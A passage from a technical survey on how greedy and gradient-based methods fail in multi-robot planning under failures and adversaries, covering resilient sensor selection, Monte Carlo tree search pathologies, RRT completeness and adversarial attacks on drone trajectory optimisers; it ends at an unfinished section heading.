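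If the designer can install exact duplicates, the remedy is simpler. Orlin and colleagues showed that duplicating only the first two greedy picks guarantees nearly 63% after one failure when k is large. Duplicating only the first guarantees half. Duplicating every pick, which uses half the budget, guarantees about 39%. The first picks matter most because greedy gains shrink as the set grows. Losing a third or later pick can remove at most a third of the total value, and it removes that much only when the first few picks hold most of the value, in which case the greedy set was already closer to the optimum.

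Orlin and colleagues kept the 38.7% guarantee for several removals by using a larger bait group, provided that r is small compared with √k. They cite later work that extends the guarantee to any r that is small compared with k. They knew of no method with a constant guarantee when a fixed fraction of the items can fail. The bound of Tzoumas and colleagues covers that case, but at high curvature it shrinks towards zero as r grows.

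### Drones that lose their cameras

Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues (2018), in *Resilient Active Target Tracking with Multiple Robots*, adapted the bait method to drones that must each follow one trajectory from their own list. For N drones and r failures, they guarantee at least

½ × max(1 − ν, 1/(r + 1), 1/(N − r))

of the best worst-case value. Here ν is the curvature computed only over the assignments that the drones could actually carry out. With six drones, three failures and complete overlap, the guarantee is one sixth.

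The simulations used six drones, each able to fly forward, back, left or right over 30 to 60 targets, while an attacker disabled three or four cameras. On average, the bait method tracked more targets than plain greedy choice under the worst attack, and came close to the brute-force optimum. In one setting with 30 targets, it kept 14 targets in view after the worst attack, 17 after an attacker chose cameras greedily and 18 after random failures. Plain greedy choice did about as well as the bait method when failures were random, so testing only random failures would have shown little of the bait method's advantage.

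The bait method described so far needs one computer that knows every drone's options. *Distributed Attack-Robust Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Planning* (Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2019) splits the team into groups whose members can all talk to each other, and each group runs the method separately. This took 0.5 to 15 milliseconds for teams of up to 100 robots, 10 to 100 times faster than the central version, and covered almost as many targets. Each group prepares for all r attacks to hit its own members, which is often too cautious, so a refined version uses information from robots up to three communication links away to estimate each group's share of the attacks. *Distributed Resilient Submodular Action Selection in Adversarial Environments* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead lets neighbours exchange choices until the whole team agrees on the set that the central method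 would have picked. Its second phase starts from an empty set, so it correctly ignores the bait.

Protecting against the worst case can greatly reduce coverage when no attack occurs. If c in the example instead covers targets 11 to 18, the greedy pair, a and c, covers 18 targets and keeps 8 after the worst removal. The bait method still picks a and b, which cover 10 and keep 9. It therefore covers eight fewer targets than greedy without an attack and one more with an attack, so its average is better only if the adversary attacks more than eight times in nine. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Planning in Uncertain and Adversarial Environments* (Zhou and Tokekar, 2021) reviews compromises between the two extremes, such as maximising the average over the worst 10% of cases.

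### Keeping the survivors in contact

After an attack, a team can keep most of its targets in view but still lose contact between its remaining robots if the lost robots were relaying their messages. *Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with k-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) adds the requirement that the communication network stay connected after any r robots fail. This is equivalent to every two robots being linked by at least r + 1 paths that share no relay robot.

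The usual proofs do not apply under this requirement, because they assume that every subset of an acceptable set is also acceptable. For example, four robots at the corners of a square, each in contact with its two neighbours, stay connected after any one failure. If the team has only three of those robots, they form a chain, and losing the middle one would disconnect the other two.

Hwang and colleagues start with a team whose network already has r + 1 separate paths between robots. Their algorithm, RES-CON, assigns the bait robots first and then the others. A robot may move only if the network would still have r + 1 separate paths with the unassigned robots at their starting positions. If no move qualifies, the robot stays where it is, so the final network survives any r robot failures.

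For target coverage, the paper states a guarantee of

[max(1 − ν, 1/(r + 1), 1/(N − r))]² × ρ × (1 − e^(−κ))/κ

of the best worst-case value that a sufficiently connected team could achieve. The factor ρ is the price of connectivity. At each greedy step, the algorithm compares the best gain among the permitted moves with the best gain among all moves, and ρ is the smallest of these ratios. Even with ρ = 1, the bound is weak when overlap is high: for eight robots and three failures it comes to about 4%.

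The pseudocode, as printed, counts the bait in its second stage, where it picks the trajectory with the largest gain over the bait and the earlier second-stage picks combined. In the example with robots a, b and c, this rule picks a and c and keeps one target, as plain greedy choice does.

The printed rule can also break the stated guarantee. In a team of three robots that always stay in contact, one may fail. Robot 1 sees targets 1 to 100, robot 2 can watch either targets 1 to 99 or only target 101, and robot 3 sees only target 102. The rule makes robot 1 the bait and sends robot 2 to target 101, so if robot 1 fails, the team keeps only two targets. It would have kept 100 if robot 2 had watched targets 1 to 99. The stated guarantee is about 16% of that, or at least 15 targets. The fault may be only a slip in the pseudocode, since the proof measures gains without the bait. If the second stage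 did the same, the team would keep all 100.

The last factor in the formula is also too high in at least one case. With r = 0 and full overlap, the formula gives a guarantee of 63%, but the two robots that could watch targets 1 and 2 achieved only 50%. That example applies here because each robot must also follow one trajectory from its own list.

The connectivity results do not depend on this. In 3,619 simulated cases, every team that RES-CON produced had the required links. When Hwang and colleagues removed the connectivity check from the bait stage, about 29% of the sparse teams lacked the required links. In another example, a team of eight loses its three bait robots. The survivors split into two groups with the earlier bait method but stayed in one group with RES-CON.

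Staying connected barely reduced performance in teams of 6 to 40 robots when the communication range was long enough, with a median ρ of 1. Below a threshold range, ρ fell towards zero and robots had to stay put in up to 44% of steps. Over repeated rounds at the shortest range tested, the worst attack disconnected RES-CON teams in 12.5% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for the earlier bait method and 27% for plain greedy choice. RES-CON prevents such splits when a team starts with enough links, so the teams that split presumably started with too few. RES-CON teams also tracked somewhat fewer targets than teams using the earlier bait method.

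For teams of up to 12, Hwang and colleagues compared coverage with the optimum found by brute force. The guarantee held in about 99.3% of cases, and in the rest the best achievable value was zero. Random scenes may seldom contain a near-duplicate as valuable as robot 2's first option, so we can't tell from these results whether the code avoided choosing one.

### Kalman filters, where greedy choice fails without an attack

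All of these guarantees require diminishing returns, which some important objectives lack. A *Kalman filter* estimates a changing state by combining a model's prediction with noisy measurements, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. A designer limited to k sensors wants to minimise the filter's total error, which is the sum of the error variances of all the quantities in the state.

Sensors can help each other here. Suppose a drone must estimate its position, its tilt and the swing of its load, with variances of 100, 1 and 4. The three are independent and change completely between measurements, so old readings are no help. The designer can buy two of three perfect sensors:

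- a range sensor, which reads the position plus 1,000 times the tilt
- a tilt sensor
- a load sensor.

The range sensor alone gives almost no information about position, because tilt dominates its reading. It reduces the total error by about 1, nearly all of it by improving the estimate of tilt. The tilt sensor also reduces the error by 1, and the load sensor reduces it by 4. The greedy method picks the load sensor and then the range sensor, which leaves an error of about 100. The range and tilt sensors together would determine the position exactly and leave an error of only 4. Increasing the position variance, with a matching increase in the effect of tilt, can make the ratio between these two errors arbitrarily large.

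*On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection for Kalman Filtering* (Ye, Roy and Sundaram, 2017) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm, greedy or not, can guarantee an error within any constant factor of the optimum, even if the system is stable and all sensors cost the same. *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack* (2020) shows that greedy choice can do arbitrarily badly even with only three state variables.

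*Sparsity in control problems* (2026) outlines the proof, which starts from a puzzle known to be hard: given a collection of triples, decide whether some of them cover every element exactly once. The proof turns each puzzle into a sensor selection problem. If the puzzle has a solution, some choice of sensors brings the error down to the minimum that the system's own noise allows. If it has none, every choice leaves an error that the construction can make arbitrarily large. An algorithm that always came within a constant factor of the best error could tell the two cases apart and so solve the puzzle.

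Greedy choice regains its 63% guarantee if the designer instead maximises the information gained from a single filter update, which *Sparsity in control problems* notes is submodular when the sensors' noises are independent. In the drone example, this measure would count everything the tilt sensor reveals about tilt, however little tilt contributes to the total error. The guarantee then applies only to the information from one update, not to long-run error.

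The attacker's problem is just as hard. The 2020 paper proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for choosing which sensors to disable can guarantee damage within a constant factor of the maximum. A greedy attack can also fall arbitrarily far short of the maximum, so a sensor network that survives a simulated greedy attack may still be vulnerable to a better one.

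## Search that follows the branch that looks best

A robot can avoid many greedy mistakes by simulating the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. But with two actions available at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion possible futures. A planner can examine only some of them, and popular methods choose which ones greedily.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree whose root is the robot's present state and whose branches are actions. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the usual loop:

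1. Start at the root and choose an action at each state, until the path reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
2. Estimate that state's value, for example by simulating random actions to the end, and add the state to the tree.
3. Include the result in the running average of every state on the path.
4. Repeat until time runs out, then take the root action with the highest average.

The best-known version is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. In the first step, it chooses the action a with the highest score

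average reward + c√(ln n / nₐ),

where n is the number of trials that have passed through the current state, nₐ is the number that took action a there, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. With c = √2, an action tried 10 times in 100 trials has a bonus of 0.96. If the search then ignores that action until n reaches a million, the bonus rises to 1.66. It keeps growing for as long as the search ignores the action, so UCT eventually returns to every action, however bad it looked.

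Given unlimited time, UCT finds the best action. At the last decision before the end of the tree, it learns each action's value from repeated trials and takes the best one in a growing share of them, so the average result there approaches the value of the best action. The same reasoning then applies at each level up to the root.

### A corridor with tempting exits

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014) constructs a tree on which this kind of search takes extremely long to find the best path. The tree is like a corridor with D exits. The first exit gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, each later one gives 1/D less, and the last gives 0. Walking past all of them gives 1. With ten exits, the rewards for leaving are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, so the results get worse the further the search goes, until it reaches the end.

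Let m_d be the number of trials that have gone past d exits, so m₀ is the total. At every exit on the first trial to reach the end of the corridor, going on must score at least as high as leaving.

1. Leaving by exit d has an average reward of exactly 1 − d/D.
2. All earlier trials that went past exit d left by a later one, so their average is at most 1 − (d + 1)/D.
3. The bonus for going on must therefore exceed the bonus for leaving by at least 1/D.

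With c = √2, this means that √(2 ln m_(d−1) / m_d) is at least 1/D, or

m_(d−1) ≥ exp(m_d / 2D²).

The number of trials that reach an exit is thus at least exponential in the number that go past it. The exponential has little effect while m_d is small, but the numbers still at least double from one exit to the one before, because going on has the lower average and so needs the larger bonus. For ten exits, working backwards from the end with the full inequality in step 3 gives these minimum numbers of trials:

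| Exits passed | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 39 | 101 | 306 | 1,358 | about 36,600 | over 10⁷⁹ |

A search that chose at random would reach the end about once in 1,024 trials.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and derives a tower of about D − 3 log₂D − 3 exponentials for the number of trials, each in the exponent of the one before. Longer corridors have a larger D and so a taller tower, which means the number of trials outgrows any tower of fixed height. With 16 exits, the number is at least e^(e^25), which has about 31 billion digits.

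A robot that takes the first of ten exits loses only a tenth of the reward. An adversary can increase this loss by halving every exit's reward, so the first exit gives 0.45 while the end still gives 1. The inequality becomes m_(d−1) ≥ exp(m_d / 8D²), which still produces a tower of exponentials if the corridor is long enough.

A search could escape by never revisiting an exit with a known reward. Orseau and Munos point out that this doesn't help if each exit leads to an endless region where every path gives the same reward, because the search never finishes exploring that region.

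In *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021) simulated the problem with 10, 100 and 1,000 levels. They ran UCT 1,000 times at each depth, with 5,000 trials per run. Even at depth 10, UCT settled on the first deceptive states. Their own method reached the deepest state, though it did worse as the depth grew. They used a discount factor of 0.95 per step. If this also applied to UCT's rewards, the reward after ten levels was worth only about 0.6, so leaving early was the right choice. But UCT would have failed without discounting too, because 5,000 trials is far fewer than 10⁷⁹.

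### Traps a few moves deep

UCT can also be slow to detect danger. In a two-player game, it picks high-scoring moves for one player and low-scoring replies for the other. One danger is a *shallow trap*, a move that lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. A robot faces a similar danger when only one of a nearby driver's many possible reactions would cause a crash.

Suppose the opponent has 20 possible replies to a move, of which 19 are harmless and worth 1, and one is ruinous and worth 0. Suppose also that a safe alternative move is worth 0.6. If the first 1,000 trials cover the replies evenly, the first move's average is 0.95. Even if every later trial uses the ruinous reply, the average takes another 584 trials to fall below 0.6. *Minimax* search, which values each position by the opponent's best reply, would value the move at 0 once it had examined all 20 replies.

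Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, found such positions even in expert chess. They looked for *soft traps*, moves that give the opponent a large advantage but not necessarily a win. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% contained at least one position where searches two and eight levels deep gave substantially different values for the best move. When both methods used a chess program's position evaluations, UCT with 50,000 trials played only about as well as a two-level minimax search. When both relied on random playouts with no chess knowledge, UCT had a success rate of 94% against four-level minimax with a similar budget. UCT's weakness therefore depends on the game and on the quality of the available evaluations.

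### When more search gives worse decisions

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that UCT can make worse decisions when given more computing time. This effect is called *lookahead pathology*, and researchers had already found it in minimax search in the 1980s.

In these invented games, every position is a win for one side or the other. A player in a losing position loses whatever they do. A player in a winning position has one move that is certain to keep the win, and each other move gives it away with probability γ. At γ = 1, every move but the safe one loses the game.

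With γ = 1 and two moves per position, the first player is certain to be winning right after the correct move and certain to be losing right after the wrong one. One level down, that player is winning in 100% of positions below the correct move and 50% of those below the wrong one. At the next level the figures are 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves at every level and is about 0.1 percentage points after ten.

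A search that explores evenly examines more positions at each deeper level, so the deepest positions dominate its averages. As the search continues, the averages for the two moves converge until its choice between them is nearly random. This happens even if the search evaluates every position perfectly, in which case looking one move ahead would always have given the right answer.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT behaves this way at γ = 1 when c is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)), where N is the number of trials. For 10,000 trials, that is about 233,000, far above the values of around 1 that planners typically use. In experiments, they also found the effect at much lower values of c. They generated 500 games up to 50 moves deep for each setting and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 trials. At γ = 1, more search made decisions worse for every exploration constant, number of available moves and evaluation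 method they tested. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when many moves were available and the search explored heavily. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost vanished.

Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that γ was above 0.9 in between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled. But γ varies during a chess game, and they left open whether the pathology occurs outside invented games. They recommend plotting performance against search time before relying on UCT in a new setting.

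### Larger bonuses and a different goal

In response to the corridor, Coquelin and Munos increased exploration by replacing ln n in the bonus with √n, which reduces the tower to two exponentials. Orseau and Munos calculate that the search would still need at least 10¹⁰⁰ trials for 25 exits, while examining every path in a full tree of that depth would take about 34 million steps. They also analysed the rule used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose bonus is proportional to √n/(nₐ + 1). If AlphaZero's learned policy rates both actions equally, the search needs at least 10²⁰⁰ trials for 20 exits.

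*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) nevertheless used a bonus of the same form to repair the theory of UCT. The original convergence proof was incomplete because it relied on an independence condition that does not hold. The rewards at each state depend on the search's earlier choices further down the tree. With a bonus proportional to n^(1/4)/nₐ^(1/2), Shah and colleagues proved that the error from searching falls in proportion to 1/√N for a tree of fixed depth. This is compatible with the corridor result because the bound's constants depend on the tree, so the rate alone does not determine how long the search takes to become useful.

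*Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to actions with random outcomes, if the probabilities stay fixed. The guarantee would not cover a robot whose adversary changes the floor's grip between trials. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) proves convergence for another variant, Robust-Power-UCT.

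Coquelin and Munos also proposed a much larger bonus that grows exponentially with the number of levels below a state. With this bonus, exploration time grows exponentially with depth instead of as a tower of exponentials. But the search then wastes time on easy problems. Even if every reward is zero in one branch and one in the other, it tries both almost equally often for a time exponential in the depth.

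Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that UCT minimises the wrong quantity. Its rule comes from problems where every trial earns a real reward, so it is designed to keep the total loss over all trials, or *cumulative regret*, low. A robot's simulated trials use only computing time, so the loss that matters is *simple regret*, the expected loss from the one action the robot finally takes. A search can reduce simple regret faster by running more trials of actions that look bad.

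Feldman and Domshlak's algorithm, BRUE, divides each simulated trial into two parts. The first explores, and the second estimates the value of the best-looking actions from there. BRUE's simple regret falls exponentially with the number of trials, whereas UCT guarantees only a polynomial rate. Feldman and Domshlak also analyse a simpler method that samples actions uniformly. For the ten-exit corridor, their formula gives a useful bound after about 29 billion trials, which is far more than it should take to reach the end at random but far fewer than 10⁷⁹.

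All of these methods assume that the simulator is accurate. Robots can also run tree search on a learned model, whose errors create further problems.

### Trees that grow towards random points

A *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT) chooses where to search without using rewards. Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation*, describe the basic version, for a robot that can move in any direction:

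1. Pick a random point.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to it.
3. Move from that state towards the point, up to a maximum distance.
4. If the motion hits no obstacle, add its end to the tree.

This method is *probabilistically complete*, meaning that if a path exists with some clearance from the obstacles, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. Kleinbort and colleagues prove this by covering the path with a chain of small overlapping balls. Once the tree has a state in one ball, any sample that lands in the next ball extends the tree into it. Each sample has the same positive chance of landing there, so the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of samples.

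An adversary can still slow RRT down by narrowing the gaps. In one example, a point robot is in a room 10 metres square, where a path 10 metres long leads to the goal and each step can be up to a metre. With a metre of clearance, the proof places 50 balls with a radius of 20 centimetres along the path, and the tree reaches the goal after at most about 40,000 samples on average. With 10 centimetres of clearance, that upper bound rises to about 40 million. RRT also guarantees only that it will find some path, and it provably does not converge to the best one.

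Many robots cannot move straight towards a random point. A car cannot slide sideways, for example, and a moving cart cannot stop at once. The planner has to apply a command for some time and compute where the robot ends up. A common greedy version tries every command for a fixed time step and keeps the one that ends closest to the random point. As Kleinbort and colleagues recount, Kunz and Stilman showed in 2014 that one of the original RRT variants is not probabilistically complete. *Completeness of Randomized Kinodynamic Planners with State-based Steering* (2015) identifies that variant as this greedy version, which combines a fixed time step with the best command.

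A simple example with a cart shows how the greedy choice can miss a solution forever. The aisle is 1.8 metres long, and the loading bay lies between 1.3 and 1.5 metres from the start. The cart can only roll forward, at 1 or 1.4 metres per second. The planner applies each command for one second, so a single command at 1.4 metres per second takes the cart to the bay.

1. If the first random point is less than 1.2 metres from the start, which happens two times in three, the lower speed ends closer to it. The planner adds the state at 1 metre.
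2. Later points within half a metre of the start are nearest to the starting state. The lower speed again ends closer to them, so the planner only finds the state at 1 metre again.
3. All other points are nearest to the state at 1 metre, from which either command would hit the wall.

The planner never tries the higher speed from the start again, however many samples it takes.

Choosing the command at random solves the problem. Points near the start still select the starting state, but the planner picks the higher speed half the time, so it finds the bay after about seven samples on average. With a finite set of commands, random choice restores probabilistic completeness even with a fixed time step. Kleinbort and colleagues proved the same for continuous commands when the planner randomly chooses both the command and its duration, provided the robot's motion varies smoothly enough with its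 state and command. *Corrections to “Probabilistic Completeness of RRT for Geometric and Kinodynamic Planning”* later repaired an error in this proof by using balls of increasing size, and the main results still hold.

A planner can also search systematically and keep refining the choices. LaValle's planning textbook uses the term *resolution completeness* for a sequence of searches in which both the time step and the spacing between commands shrink towards zero.

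The same problem arises in planning around moving obstacles, where time becomes part of the state. *DynoFluxBench* (2026) analyses ST-Db-RRT, a planner that builds its tree from a limited set of ready-made motions. Always choosing the best motion would make the planner incomplete, meaning it could miss a route that exists, so it also tries random actions, which restores completeness. If no route exists, the planner can keep searching later arrival times and never report failure, which an upper limit on time could fix.

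## Obstacles that make trajectory optimisation fail

Random trees often produce jerky paths, so many planners smooth them by *trajectory optimisation*, which gradually adjusts a whole path to reduce its cost. In 2009, *CHOMP*, by Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell, dropped the usual requirement that the starting path avoid obstacles. Its optimiser could often turn a straight line through obstacles into a usable motion for a robot arm, without a separate planner.

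### How the optimiser improves a path

The path is a list of waypoints, and its cost is the sum of a smoothness cost and a collision cost. A typical optimiser works as follows:

1. Start from a guess, such as a straight line to the goal.
2. Look up each waypoint's distance to the nearest obstacle surface, counted as negative inside an obstacle.
3. Compute the gradient, the direction of change that would raise the total cost fastest.
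4. Move the waypoints the opposite way, and repeat until the cost stops falling or time runs out.

*Robust and Efficient Quadrotor Trajectory Generation for Fast Autonomous Flight* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes Fast-Planner, a planning system for drones. Its smoothness cost acts like springs between neighbouring points, pulling the path straight, and its collision cost pushes the path away from obstacles closer than a set distance. The method resembles a potential field applied to the whole path instead of to the robot, and it can get stuck in local minima for the same reason potential fields do.

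Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, write the problem as minimising

w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)

over x, the path. J_d is the smoothness cost, J_c is the collision cost, and w_d and w_c are their weights. The positions of the obstacles, a, also appear in the formula, but the planner cannot choose them. Anything that moves nearby therefore changes the function that the planner is minimising, without touching its software or sensors.

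### A waypoint between a wall and another drone

Suppose a drone plans to fly straight down a hall, with a wall half a metre to its right and open space to its left. The planner can move only one waypoint, and only sideways. Let y be the waypoint's distance in metres to the left of the straight line. The smoothness penalty is 0.1y². The collision penalty is (0.5 − d)² when the distance d to the nearest obstacle is below 0.5 metres, and zero otherwise. In an empty hall, the straight path has a total penalty of zero.

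A second drone, 60 centimetres across, now hovers with its centre 10 centimetres to the left of the waypoint. The waypoint is inside the second drone, nearer its right edge, so the optimiser follows the slope of the cost and shifts the path right. It stops at y = −0.35, where the path is 15 centimetres from both the second drone and the wall and the cost is 0.135. This is a new local minimum, created by the second drone, and the gap is too narrow for a drone 40 centimetres wide. A path on the left, at y = 0.82, would have 42 centimetres of clearance and a cost of only 0.074, but to get there the waypoint would have to cross the middle of the second drone, where the cost is 0.64. If the second drone had hovered 10 centimetres to the right of the line instead, the optimiser would have followed the slope to the open side.

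If the second drone is centred exactly on the line, the cost falls equally fast on both sides and the gradient is ambiguous. A small nudge frees a single waypoint, as it frees a robot from a saddle. A path with many waypoints can be harder to free, because the collision cost may push some of them left and others right. *RAPTOR* (2020), which describes a planner for fast drones, traces such failures to "valleys" and "ridges" in the distance map, where the gradient changes abruptly. If a colliding path crosses a valley or ridge, the gradients can push parts of the path in opposite directions and make the optimisation fail. Ratliff and colleagues had the same problem when a robot arm's starting path went through a thin obstacle such as a table. The collision cost pushed part of the arm out on one side and pulled the rest further through on the other. They solved this by ignoring every part of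 the arm beyond the first collision, counting from the base.

### Poor conditioning and running out of time

Even when following the slope leads to a good path, the optimiser may take too long to find it. Near a minimum, the cost is shaped roughly like a bowl. The *condition number* k is the bowl's greatest curvature divided by its smallest, so a round bowl has k = 1. When k is large, the bowl is a long, narrow valley and the problem is *poorly conditioned*.

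The simplest such bowl is ½(x² + ky²). Gradient descent, which moves against the gradient by a fixed multiple s of its size, multiplies x by 1 − s and y by 1 − sk at every step. If s is more than 2/k, y overshoots further each time, but if s is very small, x hardly changes. The best compromise is s = 2/(k + 1), which shrinks the size of both errors by the factor

(k − 1)/(k + 1).

Cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 35 steps at k = 10, where the factor is 0.82, and about 3,450 steps at k = 1,000, where the factor is 0.998.

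Optimising a long path can be poorly conditioned even without obstacles. If the smoothness cost is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring waypoints, a path with 50 movable waypoints has a condition number k of about 1,050, because moving one waypoint alone makes a sharp kink and raises the cost far more than moving them all together. CHOMP compensates by rescaling each step so that a push on one waypoint spreads smoothly along the path, which reduces k to 1 for the smoothness cost alone. With this rescaling, Ratliff and colleagues found collision-free paths for 99 of 105 arm-planning problems. Plain gradient descent could not move the path out of the obstacles.

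An obstacle can worsen the conditioning by increasing the curvature of the cost in one place. In the hall example, the curvature is 0.2 for a waypoint in open space and 2.2 for one near an obstacle, so a path with one of each has k = 11. Multiplying the collision cost by 100 raises k to 1,001.

Slow progress matters because a moving robot has limited time to plan. *Safe Local Exploration for Replanning in Cluttered Unknown Environments for Micro-Aerial Vehicles* (Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) describes a drone that replans four times a second, which leaves at most 250 milliseconds for each plan. If one gradient step took a millisecond, the problem with k = 10 would take 35 milliseconds and the one with k = 1,000 about 3.5 seconds. A drone flying at 2 metres a second would travel seven metres in that time. If the optimiser doesn't finish in time, the robot has to stop, continue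 on its old path or follow a new one that is only partly optimised.

### An adversary that never needs to touch the robot

Vemprala and Kapoor ran what appears to be the first direct study of this weakness. In their simulations, a target robot crosses a map, replanning at every step, while an adversarial robot keeps moving to make the target's planning problem harder. The adversary is no faster than the target. Each robot knows the map and the other's position, but the adversary has no access to the planner's internals.

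They tested Fast-Planner with two solvers, L-BFGS and SLSQP, and Loco, an earlier planner by Oleynikova's group, with BFGS. They ran each planner with its default weights and with "conservative" ones, which put more weight on avoiding collisions. The results below are from 100 trials per case on a map dense with obstacles.

| Planner and solver | Weights | Success without adversary | Success with adversary | Hit the map | Hit the adversary |
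|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Loco, BFGS | Conservative | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Conservative | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Conservative | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

The last two columns are for trials with the adversary. When the second robot instead moved in a random straight line, the target still reached its goal 90% of the time, so a moving obstacle alone does not explain the failures.

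The optimisers also needed more iterations under attack. In one sample trial, 40% of Loco's replanning steps and 30% of Fast-Planner's exceeded the highest iteration count seen without the adversary. Limiting how close the adversary could come to the target made little difference to this effect, though that test used only ten trials.

The simulated target was easier to crash than many real robots would be. It moved at a constant speed, so it could not brake when its planner failed. The simulation also only approximated a drone's motion.

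### Was conditioning really the cause?

Vemprala and Kapoor designed the attack to raise the condition number, and they occasionally recorded very high values in Loco during attacks. This does not show that poor conditioning caused the crashes.

The adversary used the target's changes of direction as a proxy for the condition number, on the assumption that a large detour indicates a sensitive problem. In the experiments, it used a quick heuristic instead of searching for the largest detour. But a robot may turn sharply because something is in its way, even if its planning problem is well conditioned. An attack that maximises detours could therefore work by pushing the target towards walls.

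The solvers are also less vulnerable than gradient descent. Newton's method divides out the curvature in each direction, so it reaches the bottom of the bowl ½(x² + ky²) in one step, however much k stretches it. BFGS, L-BFGS and SLSQP approximate this by estimating the curvature from successive gradients. They need some steps to build the estimate, so a large k can still slow them down, but the figure of 3,450 steps does not apply to them.

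The types of crash also suggest that the optimisers got stuck in local minima. Of the 414 failures in the six cases with the adversary, 397 were collisions with the map. We would expect this if the adversary trapped the path against a fixed obstacle, as in the hall. On a second map, with few obstacles, the adversary still raised the number of iterations, but collisions with the map were rare. So making the optimisation harder was not enough to cause many crashes, although an unfinished path also has fewer obstacles to hit on an open map. Vemprala and Kapoor also say that the dense map forced the optimisers into local minima.

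Some failures may simply come from weights that favour smoothness over safety. With default weights, Fast-Planner hit obstacles in the map in 12% to 16% of trials even without an adversary, and with conservative weights it never did. In the hall, raising the smoothness weight from 0.1 to 1 moves the best path on the open side to y = 0.45, only 5 centimetres from the second drone, so even the best solution causes a collision. More weight on collisions restores the clearance on that side, but the local minimum beside the wall stays at y = −0.35 however large the weight is. This may be why conservative weights helped so much under attack but still left about half the trials failing.

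Rerunning the failed planning steps with unlimited iterations would help show whether the solver failed for lack of time. If it still returned a path through an obstacle, the cause was something else.

### Starting from several paths

If an optimiser in the hall ran twice, starting once on each side of the second drone, it would find both minima and could choose the better one. *Robust Real-time UAV Replanning Using Guided Gradient-based Optimization and Topological Paths* (2019) describes a method that searches for routes passing the obstacles in different ways and uses each to guide a separate optimisation. This guidance significantly improved the success rate of replanning. *EGO-Swarm* (2020), a planner for groups of drones, also deliberately searches for several local minima.

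Random restarts are less reliable, since many of them can end in the same bad minimum. *EGO-Planner* (2020) reports a success rate of about 70% for an optimiser of Loco's type even with random restarts, and says that starting from a collision-free path raises that rate significantly. The later version of CHOMP in *CHOMP* (2013) samples randomly to escape bad local minima, but Ratliff and colleagues had already found that this could still get stuck when time was short.

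A planner can't try every route in a crowded space. Ten pillars, each passed on the left or the right, may give 1,024 combinations. An adversary can also move after the planner has chosen a route.

Oleynikova and colleagues flew a drone through a dense forest using a planner that picks a nearby intermediate goal when its trajectory optimiser gets stuck. The planner favours places that are closer to the destination or would reveal more of the map. The new goal gives the optimiser a different and often easier problem than the one that failed.

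### Keeping a path that is known to be safe

Other repairs limit the consequences when the optimiser fails. *Robust & Asymptotically Locally Optimal UAV-Trajectory Generation* presents an optimiser that, given a valid starting path in a known environment, satisfies every constraint throughout the optimisation. The planner can stop whenever time runs out and still have a valid path. Some MPC methods get a similar benefit by starting from the previous plan and only improving it.

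A planner without this property can check its result before using it. Fast-Planner represents a path as a smooth curve controlled by a series of points, and each stretch of the curve lies within the region spanned by four consecutive points. If one of those four points is at least 90 centimetres from every obstacle, and the three gaps between consecutive points are each less than 30 centimetres, that stretch cannot touch an obstacle. If a new path fails the check, the robot can keep following the last path that passed.

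As with short-horizon MPC, that older path should end in a standstill, so the drone can hover if no new path passes the check. This works provided nothing moves into the space the drone needs for braking. An adversary who would have caused a crash can then only hold the drone in place, which may still ruin its mission. If the adversary can fly into the braking space, the check must also account for everywhere the adversary could reach before the drone stops.

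### Choosing from a library of motions

Vemprala and Kapoor suggest avoiding iterative optimisation, for example by choosing from a library of stored motions. A drone with 30 stored turns and climbs can check each one against the map and take the best one that is clear of obstacles. The number of checks is fixed, so poor conditioning cannot delay the answer. The drone also compares all the stored motions instead of following a gradient from one of them.

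But if an obstacle blocks all 30 motions in the library, the drone has no plan, even if a slightly different turn would have been clear. Oleynikova and colleagues also note that some reactive planners of this type had been demonstrated only among much sparser obstacles than those in their own tests, and could not avoid anything outside the sensor's current view. The drone also chooses greedily, so the best motion now may lead into a dead end.

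### What later attacks have shown

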